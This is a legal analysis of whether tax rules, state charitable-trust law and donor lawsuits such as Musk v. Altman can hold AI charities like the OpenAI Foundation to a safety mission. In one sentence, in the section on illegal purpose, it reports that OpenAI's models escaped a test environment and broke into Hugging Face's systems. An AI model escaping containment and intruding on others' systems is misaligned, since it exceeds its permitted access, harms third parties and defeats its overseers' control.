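A public charity usually has to show that at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public or the government. Large gifts from a single donor count towards that third only up to a limit. Dividends lower the percentage that counts as public support, but capital gains are excluded from the calculation, so the OpenAI Foundation could sell billions of dollars in shares without lowering its percentage. A charity that fails the test two years running, and does not qualify on other grounds, becomes a private foundation.

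If the Foundation became a private foundation, the 5 per cent payout rule would apply. Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, which would put the required payout at about $10 billion. In March the Foundation had announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, a tenth of that amount. If it spent only $1 billion and did not make up the $9 billion shortfall by the end of the following year, it would owe an initial tax of 30 per cent of the shortfall, or $2.7 billion.

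The campaigners' arithmetic is right, but reclassification might not create a $10 billion obligation. The 5 per cent rule excludes assets that a foundation uses directly for its exempt purpose, including its interest in a "functionally related business", one whose activities themselves advance that purpose. The Foundation would argue that its purpose is to develop AI for humanity's benefit and that OpenAI Group does this work. If the IRS agreed, the calculation would exclude most of the stake.

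The same question would decide whether the Foundation could keep control of the company. A private foundation and its insiders may together hold no more than 20 per cent of a corporation's voting stock, according to the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*. The limit rises to 35 per cent if unrelated people have effective control of the corporation. For example, if a foundation held 26 per cent of the votes in a $100 million company with one class of shares and its insiders held none, it would have $6 million in excess stock. Under the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, it would owe 10 per cent of that, or $600,000, for each tax year until the IRS acted. If it had not sold the excess by then, it would owe another 200 per cent, or $12 million.

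The OpenAI Foundation would probably count as holding 100 per cent of the votes, although its economic stake of roughly a quarter is only slightly over the limit. The regulations measure voting stock mainly by its power to elect directors, and the Foundation's Class N shares hold all of that power. The Foundation could keep its ordinary shares, because a foundation may generally hold non-voting stock when its insiders have few votes. But it would have to give up the Class N shares, which are the basis of its authority over safety.

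Section 4943 of the *Internal Revenue Code* exempts functionally related businesses from the limit on a private foundation's business holdings. Without that exemption, a foundation has five years to dispose of excess holdings it received as a gift, and the IRS can allow five more for an unusually large gift. The IRS has not publicly ruled on whether a company selling chatbot subscriptions is functionally related to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. Reclassification as a private foundation could therefore force the charity to spend more and remove its power to stop a release.

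It would also mean stricter rules on dealings with insiders. Section 4941 penalises most sales, loans and leases between a private foundation and its insiders, even when the price is fair. That could considerably constrain a board whose members run companies that do business with OpenAI.

### How often the IRS acts

The IRS examined 889 returns in the main Form 990 series in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. It also examined 77 returns from private foundations and similar bodies, 77 Forms 990-T, and 188 of the forms on which charities and their insiders report penalty taxes. Exempt organisations file about 1.5 million annual returns and notices, so the agency examined roughly one in every 1,550.

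*Rhetoric Aside, Audits of Tax-Exempt Organizations Skyrocketed in FY25* (2026), by the law firm Fox Rothschild, correctly reports that examinations of returns in the main series rose by 33 per cent in a year, but the rise began from a very low base. According to MinistryWatch, the IRS examined 666 of these returns in 2024, down from 1,343 in 2022, so the 2025 total was still about a third below the 2022 level.

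Few examinations end in revocation, according to *Statistical Trends of the Tax Exempt and Government Entities Division* (2026) by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS.

| Fiscal year | Revocations after examination | Automatic revocations |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 94 | 35,868 |
| 2022 | 53 | 57,922 |
| 2023 | 141 | 59,378 |
| 2024 | 87 | 66,267 |
| 2025 | 44 | 56,932 |

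In 2025 the IRS revoked nearly 1,300 times as many exemptions for missing returns as it did after examinations. A charity that files on time is very unlikely to lose its status. The agency is also not well placed to take on novel cases. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that the division overseeing exempt organisations lost about 32 per cent of its workforce between January 2025 and January 2026. The division's compliance checks, which are lighter reviews than examinations, had fallen by 65 per cent since 2021, and it was passing unfinished checks to four remaining employees.

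Congress requires the IRS to review each tax-exempt hospital's community benefit activities at least once every three years. Agents do this by answering a 17-question survey from public information, without contacting the hospital. TIGTA found in 2025 that the vague definition of community benefit made it hard to tell whether hospitals were doing enough to justify their exemption. No comparable law requires the IRS to review AI laboratories, and "benefits all of humanity" is vaguer than the hospital standard. According to EY's (2026) summary, the division's priorities for 2026 included groups that help college athletes earn money from their names and images.

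### Why outsiders cannot force the IRS to act

Anyone can send the IRS a complaint about a charity, as the Midas Project did, but the agency does not have to investigate. The Supreme Court has also made it very difficult to sue the IRS for doing too little.

In *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), low-income people and groups representing them challenged an IRS ruling that let hospitals keep their charitable status while giving less free care. Some of them said that hospitals had refused to treat them. The Court held that they had no standing because the hospitals, not the IRS, had turned them away, and it was speculative whether a stricter tax rule would have changed the hospitals' decisions. Some hospitals might have preferred to give up the exemption.

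*Allen v. Wright* (1984) reached the same result on stronger facts. Parents of Black children in public schools alleged that the IRS was failing to deny exemptions to private schools that discriminated by race, and that this made their children's schools harder to desegregate. The Court accepted that attending a segregated school was a real injury. But it held that the injury's link to the IRS's conduct was too weak, because nobody could say how many private schools would change their policies if they lost the exemption, or how many parents would then move their children.

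Someone worried about an AI model would have a harder case than either group. They would need to show that the model injured them, trace the injury to the IRS's failure to revoke an exemption, and show that revocation would probably have changed the laboratory's conduct. The last step is especially difficult when the company that releases the model already pays tax, as OpenAI Group does.

Secrecy also makes outside pressure harder. Tax returns and return information are generally confidential under section 6103 of the tax code, according to Treasury regulations reprinted by Tax Notes. A charity's Form 990 is public, but the IRS may not disclose that it is auditing the charity or what it has found. The IRS publishes the names of organisations whose exemption it has revoked, but if it closes a case quietly or settles with the charity, a complainant may never find out.

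### Whether the threat of revocation changes conduct

The best argument for tax law as a safeguard is that the IRS can bargain. A charity with a great deal to lose may accept conditions that the agency could not order directly. In 1999, after years of complaints about the trustees' pay and conduct, the IRS told the Bishop Estate, a multibillion-dollar educational charity in Hawaii, that it would lose its exemption unless its five trustees left. All five had left by the end of the year.

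In principle, the IRS could put the same pressure on the OpenAI Foundation, because the foundation could owe tax on its shares. To keep its exemption, the foundation could agree to an independent board or better procedures for handling conflicts of interest, which might make its supervision of safety more credible. But the IRS would need to identify a violation of tax law before it could threaten the exemption. Its case against the Bishop Estate was based on insiders' pay and dealings, which are familiar tax questions, but it has no comparable rule on when an AI model is ready for release.

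*Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983) is the strongest authority for a wider IRS power. The IRS had revoked the exemption of a religious university that banned interracial dating among its students, and the Supreme Court upheld the revocation 8–1. It held that a charity must not act contrary to established public policy, even if it otherwise meets the requirements of section 501(c)(3). An AI charity's critics could argue that recklessly releasing a dangerous system is also incompatible with being charitable.

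The difficulty is showing that the policy is established. The Court said the IRS should refuse exemption on this ground only where "there can be no doubt" that the conduct violates fundamental public policy. On racial discrimination in education, the Court could point to decades of court decisions, civil rights statutes and presidential orders. Congress has set no general standard for when an AI model is safe to release, and in 2025 the White House made faster AI development a national goal.

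Officials could also use a looser test for political ends. In May 2025 President Trump said his administration would take away Harvard University's exemption, although federal law makes it a crime for a president to ask the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer.

The IRS can also deny exemption to an organisation with a substantial illegal purpose, as it did in Revenue Ruling 75-384 with a group that planned civil disobedience. This ground does not fit accidents well. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain argued that the incident was foreseeable and avoidable, but failing to contain a model is different from setting out to break the law.

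After losing in the Supreme Court, Bob Jones University kept its ban on interracial dating until 2000 and operated without a tax exemption until 2017.

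## When a stated mission legally binds a charity's assets

Bob Jones University could keep its ban on interracial dating by giving up its tax exemption. A charity can't avoid state charity law the same way, because that law applies to its property. Money that a charity accepts for one purpose has to go to that purpose even if the IRS revokes its exemption. A mission statement can therefore bind a charity more tightly under state law than under tax law, depending on which document contains it and how much it promises.

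### The elements of a charitable trust

A charitable trust requires a person, known as the settlor, who shows an intention to create the trust, property for it to hold, and a charitable purpose. Judge Gonzalez Rogers applied this test in her January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*.

An AI nonprofit can usually show that its purpose is charitable. The Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that California courts use as a guide, counts the advancement of knowledge as charitable, along with any other purpose that benefits the community enough. Research on making AI safe would easily qualify, and so would building AI for public use.

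The donor's intention is more often in dispute. Under the Restatement, an unrestricted gift to a charity creates no trust, but a gift for a specific purpose does. If a donor sends an AI institute $1 million without specifying a use, the institute can spend it on anything within its purposes. If the donor specifies in a letter that the money is for testing models for dangerous capabilities, the institute holds it in trust and cannot spend it on advertising.

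OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were unrestricted because their purpose matched its own mission. Gonzalez Rogers replied that a donor can create a trust without asking for anything beyond the charity's existing mission. For example, a gift to a research hospital to support medical research creates a trust, even though the hospital already does medical research. She left for trial the question of whether Musk had attached any terms to his gifts.

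### How a charitable corporation differs

AI charities are usually corporations, which own their property outright instead of holding it as trustees. A court then has to decide whether the purpose clause in the certificate of incorporation legally restricts how the charity uses that property, as a trust deed would.

In California, a charity's stated mission can legally bind its assets. The state's supreme court held in *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles* (1953) that a purely charitable corporation holds all its assets in charitable trust because it has declared its purposes, even if its donors never said what their gifts were for.

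Delaware has a looser rule, which its Supreme Court set in *Denckla v. Independence Foundation* (1963). After William Donner died, the members of a charitable foundation he had founded and endowed split into two factions. The directors gave about 55 per cent of the assets, roughly $25 million, to a new foundation with the same purposes, which one faction would run. Two of Donner's adoptive daughters sued, and one argued on appeal that the directors were trustees and could not hand trust funds to someone else. The court held that unrestricted gifts to a charitable corporation create no trust in the technical sense. The corporation must use the money for the purposes in its certificate, but corporate law, not trust law, governs its directors' conduct.

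The same court explained what this means for directors in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). Fred Kirby had removed his siblings from a foundation's board and installed his wife and children. The court refused to remove him, partly because the foundation's assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million under his management. It said that judges cannot second-guess the "facially valid decisions" of a charity's directors any more than those of a company's directors. But because the foundation had a charitable purpose, the court added that any action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals, or that jeopardises its assets, is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers.

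### What happens to older assets when the purpose changes

A charity can amend its purpose clause, but the assets it already holds may remain tied to the old one. The main California authority is the Court of Appeal's *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977).

Queen of Angels had run a hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. In 1971 its board leased the hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years, at a minimum rent of $800,000 a year that later rose to $1 million. The board planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics in poor parts of the city. The court accepted that the clinics were a worthy cause and that the articles of incorporation allowed them. It still ruled against the board, because the corporation's primary purpose was to operate a hospital. Queen of Angels had to keep running the hospital or give up its assets to the successors named in its articles.

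The judges looked first at the corporation's articles and then at its conduct. It had run a hospital for more than 40 years, raised money for one, and told state, county and federal tax authorities that it was a hospital. The court said that these acts "further bind" it to that purpose.

Queen of Angels had changed what it did without changing its stated purpose. *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), which the court in that case treated as controlling, is closer to the situation of a charity that deletes a promise from its stated purpose. The college had taught osteopathy since 1914. In 1961 its trustees decided to strike the word "osteopathic" from its purposes and become a conventional medical school. California's supreme court let a lawsuit to stop them proceed, although nobody argued that conventional medicine was a worse use of the money. The court ruled on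 the allegations alone, before any trial.

In California, a charity probably cannot free its existing property from a purpose by deleting that purpose from its stated mission, but it can raise new money for a new purpose. Massachusetts's highest court took a similar approach in a 1986 hospital case, at least for restricted gifts, which stay tied to the purpose that applied before the charity amended its mission.

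Delaware law is less settled, since neither *Denckla* nor *Oberly* involved an amended purpose. *Denckla* holds that the certificate defines the directors' duty, so directors could argue that amending it changes their duty over everything the charity owns. Opponents could answer that an amendment removing the core of the old purpose is a palpable threat to the charity's goals.

### How a court can redirect charitable property

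When a charity's purpose fails through nobody's fault, a court can use its power of *cy pres*, from an old French phrase meaning "as near as possible". The legal scholar Evelyn Brody (2004) describes it as a saving device that courts traditionally use to do what the donor would have wanted in circumstances the donor did not foresee.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* describes a two-step test for changing a charity's purpose. The court first decides whether the existing purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful. If it has, the court then decides whether the proposed new purpose is close enough to the old one. The state attorney general takes part in the case.

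Suppose a donor endows a fund to publish the weights of every model an institute trains, and Congress later bans publishing the most capable ones. A court could redirect the money to giving approved researchers access to those models, but it would be unlikely to redirect it to a consumer app. Without a ban, if the directors merely thought of a better use for the money, the court would not redirect it, because the original purpose could still be carried out.

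Bloomberg Law doubted that OpenAI could show a need to change its purpose, but OpenAI kept its purpose, so no court decided whether it could show one. It is also unclear whether a Delaware corporation needs a court's permission to use unrestricted assets for a new purpose, because *Denckla* treats those assets as a matter of corporate law.

### Which state's law governs a Delaware charity in California

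Courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, such as its bylaws and board meetings. California makes an exception when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction.

The nonprofits that opposed OpenAI's restructuring relied on this exception in their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They accepted that Delaware law governed OpenAI's internal procedures but argued that California law governed the trust over its assets, because OpenAI had built up those assets in California and had always had its headquarters there. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) while cooperating with the attorneys general of both states.

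Gonzalez Rogers later accepted the same reasoning. She was deciding whether a California statute allowed Musk to sue, so she did not settle which state's law determines whether an amendment releases older assets. The choice of state law could change the result, because a California judge would start from *Holt* and a Delaware judge from *Denckla*. An AI charity with a Delaware certificate and a California office should assume that both states' rules may apply.

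### The nonprofits' petition and OpenAI's reply

The petitioners wrote to California's attorney general on 9 April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end its nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI abandoned that plan on 5 May and replied to the petition ten days later, so its lawyers could dismiss many of the objections as aimed at a restructuring it no longer intended.

OpenAI's 2015 and 2020 certificates of incorporation give less support to a safety purpose than either the petitioners or OpenAI's lawyers suggested. The petitioners wrote that safe AI was core to OpenAI's purpose under both certificates, and OpenAI's lawyers described the mission as developing safe AGI. The 2015 purpose clause does not mention safety. The 2020 clause, which the petitioners quoted at length, does mention it, but says that the corporation "may" support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" AGI, not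 that it must.

The clause therefore permits safety work without expressly requiring it. A duty of safety has to be inferred from the main purpose, on the reasoning that an AGI that causes a disaster does not benefit all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, appears to read it that way. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". This press release shows how an official who can enforce the certificate understands it, though it cannot amend the certificate.

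A second disagreement is whether OpenAI exists to build AGI or to make sure that AGI turns out well. OpenAI's lawyers once wrote that the mission was to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity. *Not for Private Gain* treats building AGI as only a means and quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." If he was right, the purpose could require OpenAI to slow down or help a competitor. The certificate supports Brockman's view, since the stated purpose is to "ensure" a result and research is one way to achieve it.

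The petitioners' most concrete complaint was that in 2020 OpenAI replaced its original aim of open-sourcing technology "when applicable" with a promise to distribute it. They argued that OpenAI made the change to benefit Microsoft and other investors, and that it could not put assets it already held toward the new purpose. They acknowledged that there were serious arguments against open-sourcing AI, but under *Queen of Angels* those arguments would not matter, because the court does not ask whether the new use is better.

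OpenAI's reply does not address this argument, though the company could have given two good answers. The phrase "when applicable" lets the directors judge when openness is appropriate, and OpenAI's current technology would be hard to trace to what it owned before April 2020. By then it had released GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, but investors paid for most of what followed. However, OpenAI had told the IRS in 2016 that it would make its research freely available, and *Queen of Angels* gives weight to such statements. The promise of openness may therefore bind OpenAI's early assets more firmly than any promise of safety.

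The petitioners counted everything the nonprofit had in 2019 as charitable assets, including its staff, research and intellectual property. OpenAI's lawyers accepted for the sake of argument that a trust covered all the nonprofit's assets, but said these were now mainly its stakes in the for-profit company. They also said the nonprofit had diverted nothing, because it had received fair value, according to an independent valuation, when it transferred its technology in 2019.

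If the charity's assets are its shares, the trust governs how the charity votes and spends its money. It affects the safety of the models only through the charity's control of the company. But receiving fair value for its assets is not a complete defence for a charity. Queen of Angels was to receive at least $800,000 a year in rent and still could not abandon its hospital. OpenAI is in a better position because its original purpose was to "provide funding" for AI research, development and distribution, and a charity with that purpose can let a company do the work.

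**Whether nonprofit control is part of the purpose.** The petitioners argued that the 2019 transfer was lawful only because the nonprofit's board controlled the new company, and that this control had already failed in November 2023, when the board fired Altman but could not prevent his return. *Not for Private Gain* used *Oberly* to make the fullest case for control. Its signatories argued that control of a leading AI company could advance the mission more than any amount of money, so giving up control would be a palpable threat to the charity's purpose.

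OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would keep control, including a veto over changes to the company's mission. It said the board was stronger after 2023, with five new independent directors and a whistleblower hotline. But it described keeping control as the board's choice and did not concede that the law required it.

The purpose clauses that the petitioners quoted do not mention control of a company, so the case for requiring the nonprofit to keep control depends on *Oberly*'s threat test. That case is still strong. The directors in *Denckla* could give away more than half of their foundation's assets because the recipient was a charity with the same purposes, whereas OpenAI's original plan would have moved authority over AGI to directors with a duty to consider shareholders' profits.

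The petitioners and OpenAI disagreed about whether commercial work serves the charity's purpose. The petitioners saw an irreconcilable conflict between maximising profit and developing AI safely. OpenAI answered that it could not influence AGI without being at the forefront of the technology, and that donations could not pay for this. It said that GPT-3 had needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier, and that Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025. It added that ChatGPT was free and that more than 500 million people had used it.

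A court would probably accept OpenAI's argument that a charity might need a commercial business as a reasonable judgement about means, which *Oberly* leaves to the directors. But that argument is not a reason for the business to take any given risk, so accepting it would not settle whether a particular product was safe to release.

The petitioners wanted the attorney general to sue and to have OpenAI's charitable assets moved to independent charities. They wanted the assets valued at no less than the $97.4 billion a group led by Musk had offered for them. OpenAI called the offer a sham and said the claims behind the request had no legal basis.

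### Why a duty of safety is hard to enforce

The California cases depended on differences that a judge could identify, such as those between a hospital and an outpatient clinic, or between an osteopathic college and one that teaches another kind of medicine. It is harder to judge whether a decision "benefits all of humanity." One laboratory could release a model because millions of people would find it useful, another could withhold the same model because a few might misuse it, and both could plausibly say they were serving humanity.

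A broad purpose usually helps the directors. The foundation in *Denckla* existed to promote "the well-being of mankind", and the court found that this purpose gave the board very wide discretion. A court would probably uphold a board's carefully considered decision to release a model, even if many experts thought it unwise.

A challenger would have a better chance with evidence that does not require a judge to decide how dangerous a model is. For example, the petitioners alleged that Altman had misled the board about OpenAI's safety processes. A judge can determine whether directors received accurate information without assessing AI risk.

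A court could also judge the directors against their own findings. Suppose a laboratory's safety committee reports that a model would help amateurs make a biological weapon, and the board releases it unchanged that week to meet an investor's deadline. The directors could hardly defend the release as a judgement about what benefits humanity. A legal challenge would be much harder to win in the more common case, where the committee is divided and the board adds some safeguards before release.

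### How firmly different promises bind

A specific promise gives a court a standard to apply, but the promise must also be in a document with legal force. The documents below are ranked from strongest to weakest.

| Where the promise appears | What it binds | How the charity can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose clause | All the charity's assets | Amend the certificate, though older assets may stay bound |
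| 2. Written gift restriction | That gift | Obtain the donor's release, where the law allows it, or a court order |
| 3. Contract | The parties to it | Renegotiate, or breach it and face a claim |
| 4. Board policy | Officers and staff | Hold a board vote |
| 5. Published charter | Nothing by itself, but it is evidence of how the board understands the purpose | Publish a new version |
| 6. Mission line on Form 990 | Nothing by itself, but it is evidence of the purpose | Change the next return |
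| 7. Public remark | Usually nothing | Stop making it |

A gift restriction can be harder to escape than a purpose clause, but it ranks second because it covers only one gift. Even a precise contract may protect the public poorly, since the parties can change it without asking anyone else. For example, OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence, but the petitioners cited reports that OpenAI was considering dropping the exclusion to attract investment.

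The mission line in a tax filing ranks low as evidence of a charity's legal purpose, even though *Queen of Angels* gave weight to statements made to tax authorities. The hospital's statements in that case matched its articles and decades of practice, so they confirmed a purpose the court had already found. A mission line that goes further than the certificate of incorporation has much less support.

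Public remarks rank last because of how the court treated a letter in *Oberly*. In 1966 Fred Kirby's father, who then ran the foundation, wrote that he hoped future generations of the family would help manage it. The court gave the letter no legal weight because he could have put his wish into the certificate but did not. It would have considered the letter only if the certificate had been ambiguous. A remark can matter more if it persuades someone to give money, because it may then help prove the terms of the gift.

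A public promise can gain some legal force when signed agreements refer to it. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles on its website, contains a "stop-and-assist" commitment: if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Investors and employees in the for-profit company OpenAI created in 2019 signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came before their financial interests. These agreements helped protect OpenAI from investors who might object if it followed the Charter, but they did not give the public a right to enforce it.

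In October 2025, as a condition of not objecting to the recapitalisation, Jennings required OpenAI Group PBC to use the Charter's principles in carrying out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. The stop-and-assist commitment is now part of what OpenAI has promised a regulator, but someone would still have to decide whether a rival shared OpenAI's values and was close enough to AGI for the commitment to apply.

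### A vague promise and a specific one

OpenAI's 2020 certificate refers to safe development. A certificate is the strongest kind of document for such a promise, but the wording is vague. Nobody could object to the charity spending money on safety research, and the wording supports reading safety into the main purpose. However, it permits safety work without requiring it and sets no level of acceptable risk. A court would probably enforce it only against extreme conduct, such as the release of the weapons-capable model described above.

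OpenAI made a much more specific promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A court could check compliance against usage records. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

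The pledge was precise enough to enforce, but OpenAI made it in a public announcement, the weakest place in the ranking. Even if the board had also adopted it as policy, the board could have withdrawn it by a vote. The pledge would have been much stronger in a gift agreement. If a donor had given the nonprofit $10 million for the team on the written condition that the team receive the promised computing power, OpenAI could not simply have closed the team and spent the remaining money on something else.

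## Private lawsuits and what Musk v. Altman decided

A donor who puts a safety condition in a gift agreement can enforce it only if a court will hear the complaint. The beneficiary of a private trust can sue if the trustee misuses the money. For example, a niece whose uncle left money for her education can sue a trustee who spends it on himself. A charity's beneficiary is the public, and courts have traditionally allowed only the state attorney general to sue, acting on the public's behalf.

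This rule protects charities from lawsuits by people who simply disagree with their boards. If any member of the public could sue, a charity might spend much of its money defending itself. An AI laboratory would be especially exposed to such suits, because some people think it should release its models sooner and others think it should not build them at all.

### Who can sue over a charity's purpose

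The plaintiffs in *Holt*, the case about the osteopathic college, were trustees whom the majority had outvoted. California's supreme court let them sue partly because an attorney general cannot watch every charity and may never hear about misconduct inside one. The court wanted to spare charities from "harassing litigation", but thought that risk came from the general public rather than from trustees, who are few and whose job is to manage the charity.

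Section 5142 of the California Corporations Code now lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust by a nonprofit corporation:

- the corporation itself, or a member suing in its name
- an officer or director
- a person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets held in trust
- the attorney general, or a "relator", meaning a private person whom the attorney general authorises to sue

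A private plaintiff other than a relator must notify the attorney general, who may join the case.

The list is effectively shorter for a charity like OpenAI, whose 2016 bylaws made the directors its only members. A dissenting director is probably the private person best placed to enforce a safety purpose, because directors can see internal test results and can sue without having donated.

Removing a director from the board does not end a lawsuit she has already filed. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), a director of a San Diego charity sued her fellow directors, who then did not re-elect her. California's supreme court held that she could continue the case. A director who leaves before suing does not have this protection. If section 5142 applied to OpenAI, the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 would have needed to sue before they left the board.

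Some courts also let a small, identifiable group of beneficiaries sue. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), the District of Columbia's highest court heard a challenge to the closure of a charitable home for poor, elderly widows because the women eligible to live there were a limited class with much at stake. A charity meant to benefit all of humanity has no such group.

Former employees know a lot about a laboratory's conduct, but they generally cannot sue over its charitable purpose either. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that the organisation had abandoned its nonprofit roots. Such a brief lets outsiders inform the judge, but not demand documents, appeal a ruling or continue the case if the plaintiff settles.

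### When a donor can sue

States disagree about whether donors can sue over how a charity uses their gifts. Under the traditional rule, a donor who gives money outright has no more right to sue than a stranger does.

*Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997) is a leading example. The Herzog Foundation had given the university money for scholarships in medical subjects. After the university closed its nursing school in 1991, the foundation sued, alleging that the scholarship money had gone into general funds. Connecticut's supreme court refused to hear the claim. It held that a donor who had not reserved a right to enforce a gift's restrictions could not sue, and that enforcement belonged to the attorney general.

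A California court reached the opposite result in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). The donor had endowed a chair in cardiothoracic surgery at UCLA to support basic research. If UCLA failed to meet the gift's conditions, the endowment would go to another medical school. The donor alleged that UCLA had not appointed anyone with the required qualifications. UCLA argued that only the attorney general could sue, but the Court of Appeal disagreed.

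The American Law Institute has changed its position on whether a settlor can sue to enforce a charitable trust. Section 391 of its Restatement (Second) of Trusts, from 1959, expressly denied settlors this right. Section 94 of the Restatement (Third), from 2012, includes the settlor among those who can enforce a charitable trust. The change has legal force only where a court or legislature adopts it, because Restatements are not statutes.

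A donor can avoid much of this uncertainty by drafting the gift agreement carefully. The agreement could require outside testing of every model the gift helps fund, give the donor an express right to enforce that condition, and send the remaining money to another AI safety charity if the laboratory breaks the condition. Naming another charity is usually better for the donor's taxes than taking the money back, because a donor with a real chance of recovering the gift can lose the deduction.

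### The first rulings in Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit is the most important test so far of whether a donor can hold an AI charity to its founding promises. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and withdrew that case in June. He sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and others in federal court on 5 August 2024 and added Microsoft as a defendant that November.

Musk then asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company while the case went on. To get one, a plaintiff must usually show, among other things, that he is likely to win and that waiting for a trial would cause harm that money cannot repair. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 4 March 2025, writing that Musk had "not demonstrated likelihood of success on the merits", as Fortune (2025) reported.

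The judge rejected most of the grounds for the injunction outright. She found no evidence for the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had barred investors from funding rivals (Fortune, 2025). She also dismissed a complaint about two OpenAI board members with ties to Microsoft, because both had left the board by the time Musk sued.

The charitable trust claim, Musk's main one, was much closer. Gonzalez Rogers called the existence of a trust a "toss-up" on the evidence so far, which was not enough for an injunction. But she wrote that if there was a trust, making OpenAI keep its corporate form during a fast-moving case would not be unfair to it, and she offered an early trial.

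In April 2025 she split the case, setting the dispute over OpenAI's founding promises for trial in spring 2026 and putting the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). California's attorney general declined to join Musk's side that month, so Musk had to rely on his own right to sue.

### Why the judge let Musk sue as a donor

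In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that no charitable trust existed. A judge can grant summary judgment only if the facts that matter are not genuinely disputed, and must read the evidence in favour of the side opposing it. Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion in full in January 2026.

OpenAI argued that California courts had adopted the Second Restatement but not the Third Restatement's rule that lets settlors sue. Gonzalez Rogers replied in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that California judges regularly treat the Third Restatement as an update of the Second, and that OpenAI had cited no case requiring them to adopt it one provision at a time. She added that Musk could sue even without that rule, because a donor has a special interest in how a charity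 carries out the gift's purpose.

This reasoning is persuasive about where the law is heading but less secure as a statement of current California law. *L.B. Research* involved a detailed agreement that specified what would happen if UCLA broke it, whereas Musk's alleged terms came from emails and conversations. Section 5142 does not mention donors. It requires a reversionary, contractual or property interest, and Gonzalez Rogers relied on Musk's special interest together with an "arguable quasi-contractual interest". California courts can read the statute more narrowly, because a federal trial judge's interpretation of state law does not bind them.

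### Gifts through donor-advised funds

OpenAI also objected to Musk's standing because his gifts had reached it through YC.org and donor-advised funds. A donor to a donor-advised fund takes the tax deduction at once and gives up ownership of the money, and the sponsoring charity doesn't have to follow the donor's recommendations. OpenAI argued that the money was no longer Musk's when it arrived, so he had no legal interest in what happened to it.

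Its main authority was *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a donor sued the sponsor of his donor-advised fund over its fees. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that he had no standing. He had kept the right to recommend grants, but not to decide how the sponsor paid its expenses.

Gonzalez Rogers found three differences from *Pinkert*. Musk was suing the charity that received the money, not the sponsor. He had kept a right to recommend grants and used it to send the money to OpenAI. And the trial judge in *Pinkert* had distinguished that case from one in which a donor sues to enforce a restriction on a gift. Gonzalez Rogers thought a ruling for OpenAI would leave many charitable trusts with only the attorney general to enforce them.

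Her conclusion matters to many donors besides Musk, because donor-advised funds are a common way to make large gifts. But OpenAI's argument has some merit. If the fund owned the money, the fund was arguably the donor, and any conditions should appear in its grant to OpenAI. A donor who uses one of these funds would be safer asking the sponsor to put the safety condition in the grant letter as well.

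### What Musk said he had been promised

Musk claimed that his donations required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and to be open source. He did not claim that they required OpenAI to deploy its models safely.

Musk might have found some evidence for a safety term. According to the order, the founders had agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". But enforcing such a term would have required the court to define safety, which is difficult, whereas a judge can determine fairly easily whether an organisation is a nonprofit or has published its code.

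Enforcing the open-source term could have reduced safety, because a ruling that OpenAI must publish its technology might have forced it to release the weights of models that its own staff considered too dangerous to share. OpenAI could have argued that its certificate promised openness only "when applicable", but Musk's claim was about the terms of his gifts, which might have been stricter.

The parties disputed the evidence for both terms. Musk described the terms in his deposition, and emails from the founding period gave his account some support. Microsoft pointed out that OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption disclosed no agreement with him.

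### The emails and notes from 2017

The liveliest evidence was about a few months in 2017, when the founders were arguing over how to raise more money. Musk had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow". Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, appeared to prefer a for-profit affiliate.

On 20 September, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to staying with it as a nonprofit. He did not want to be "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Altman answered the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman also sent word that he wanted to continue with that structure.

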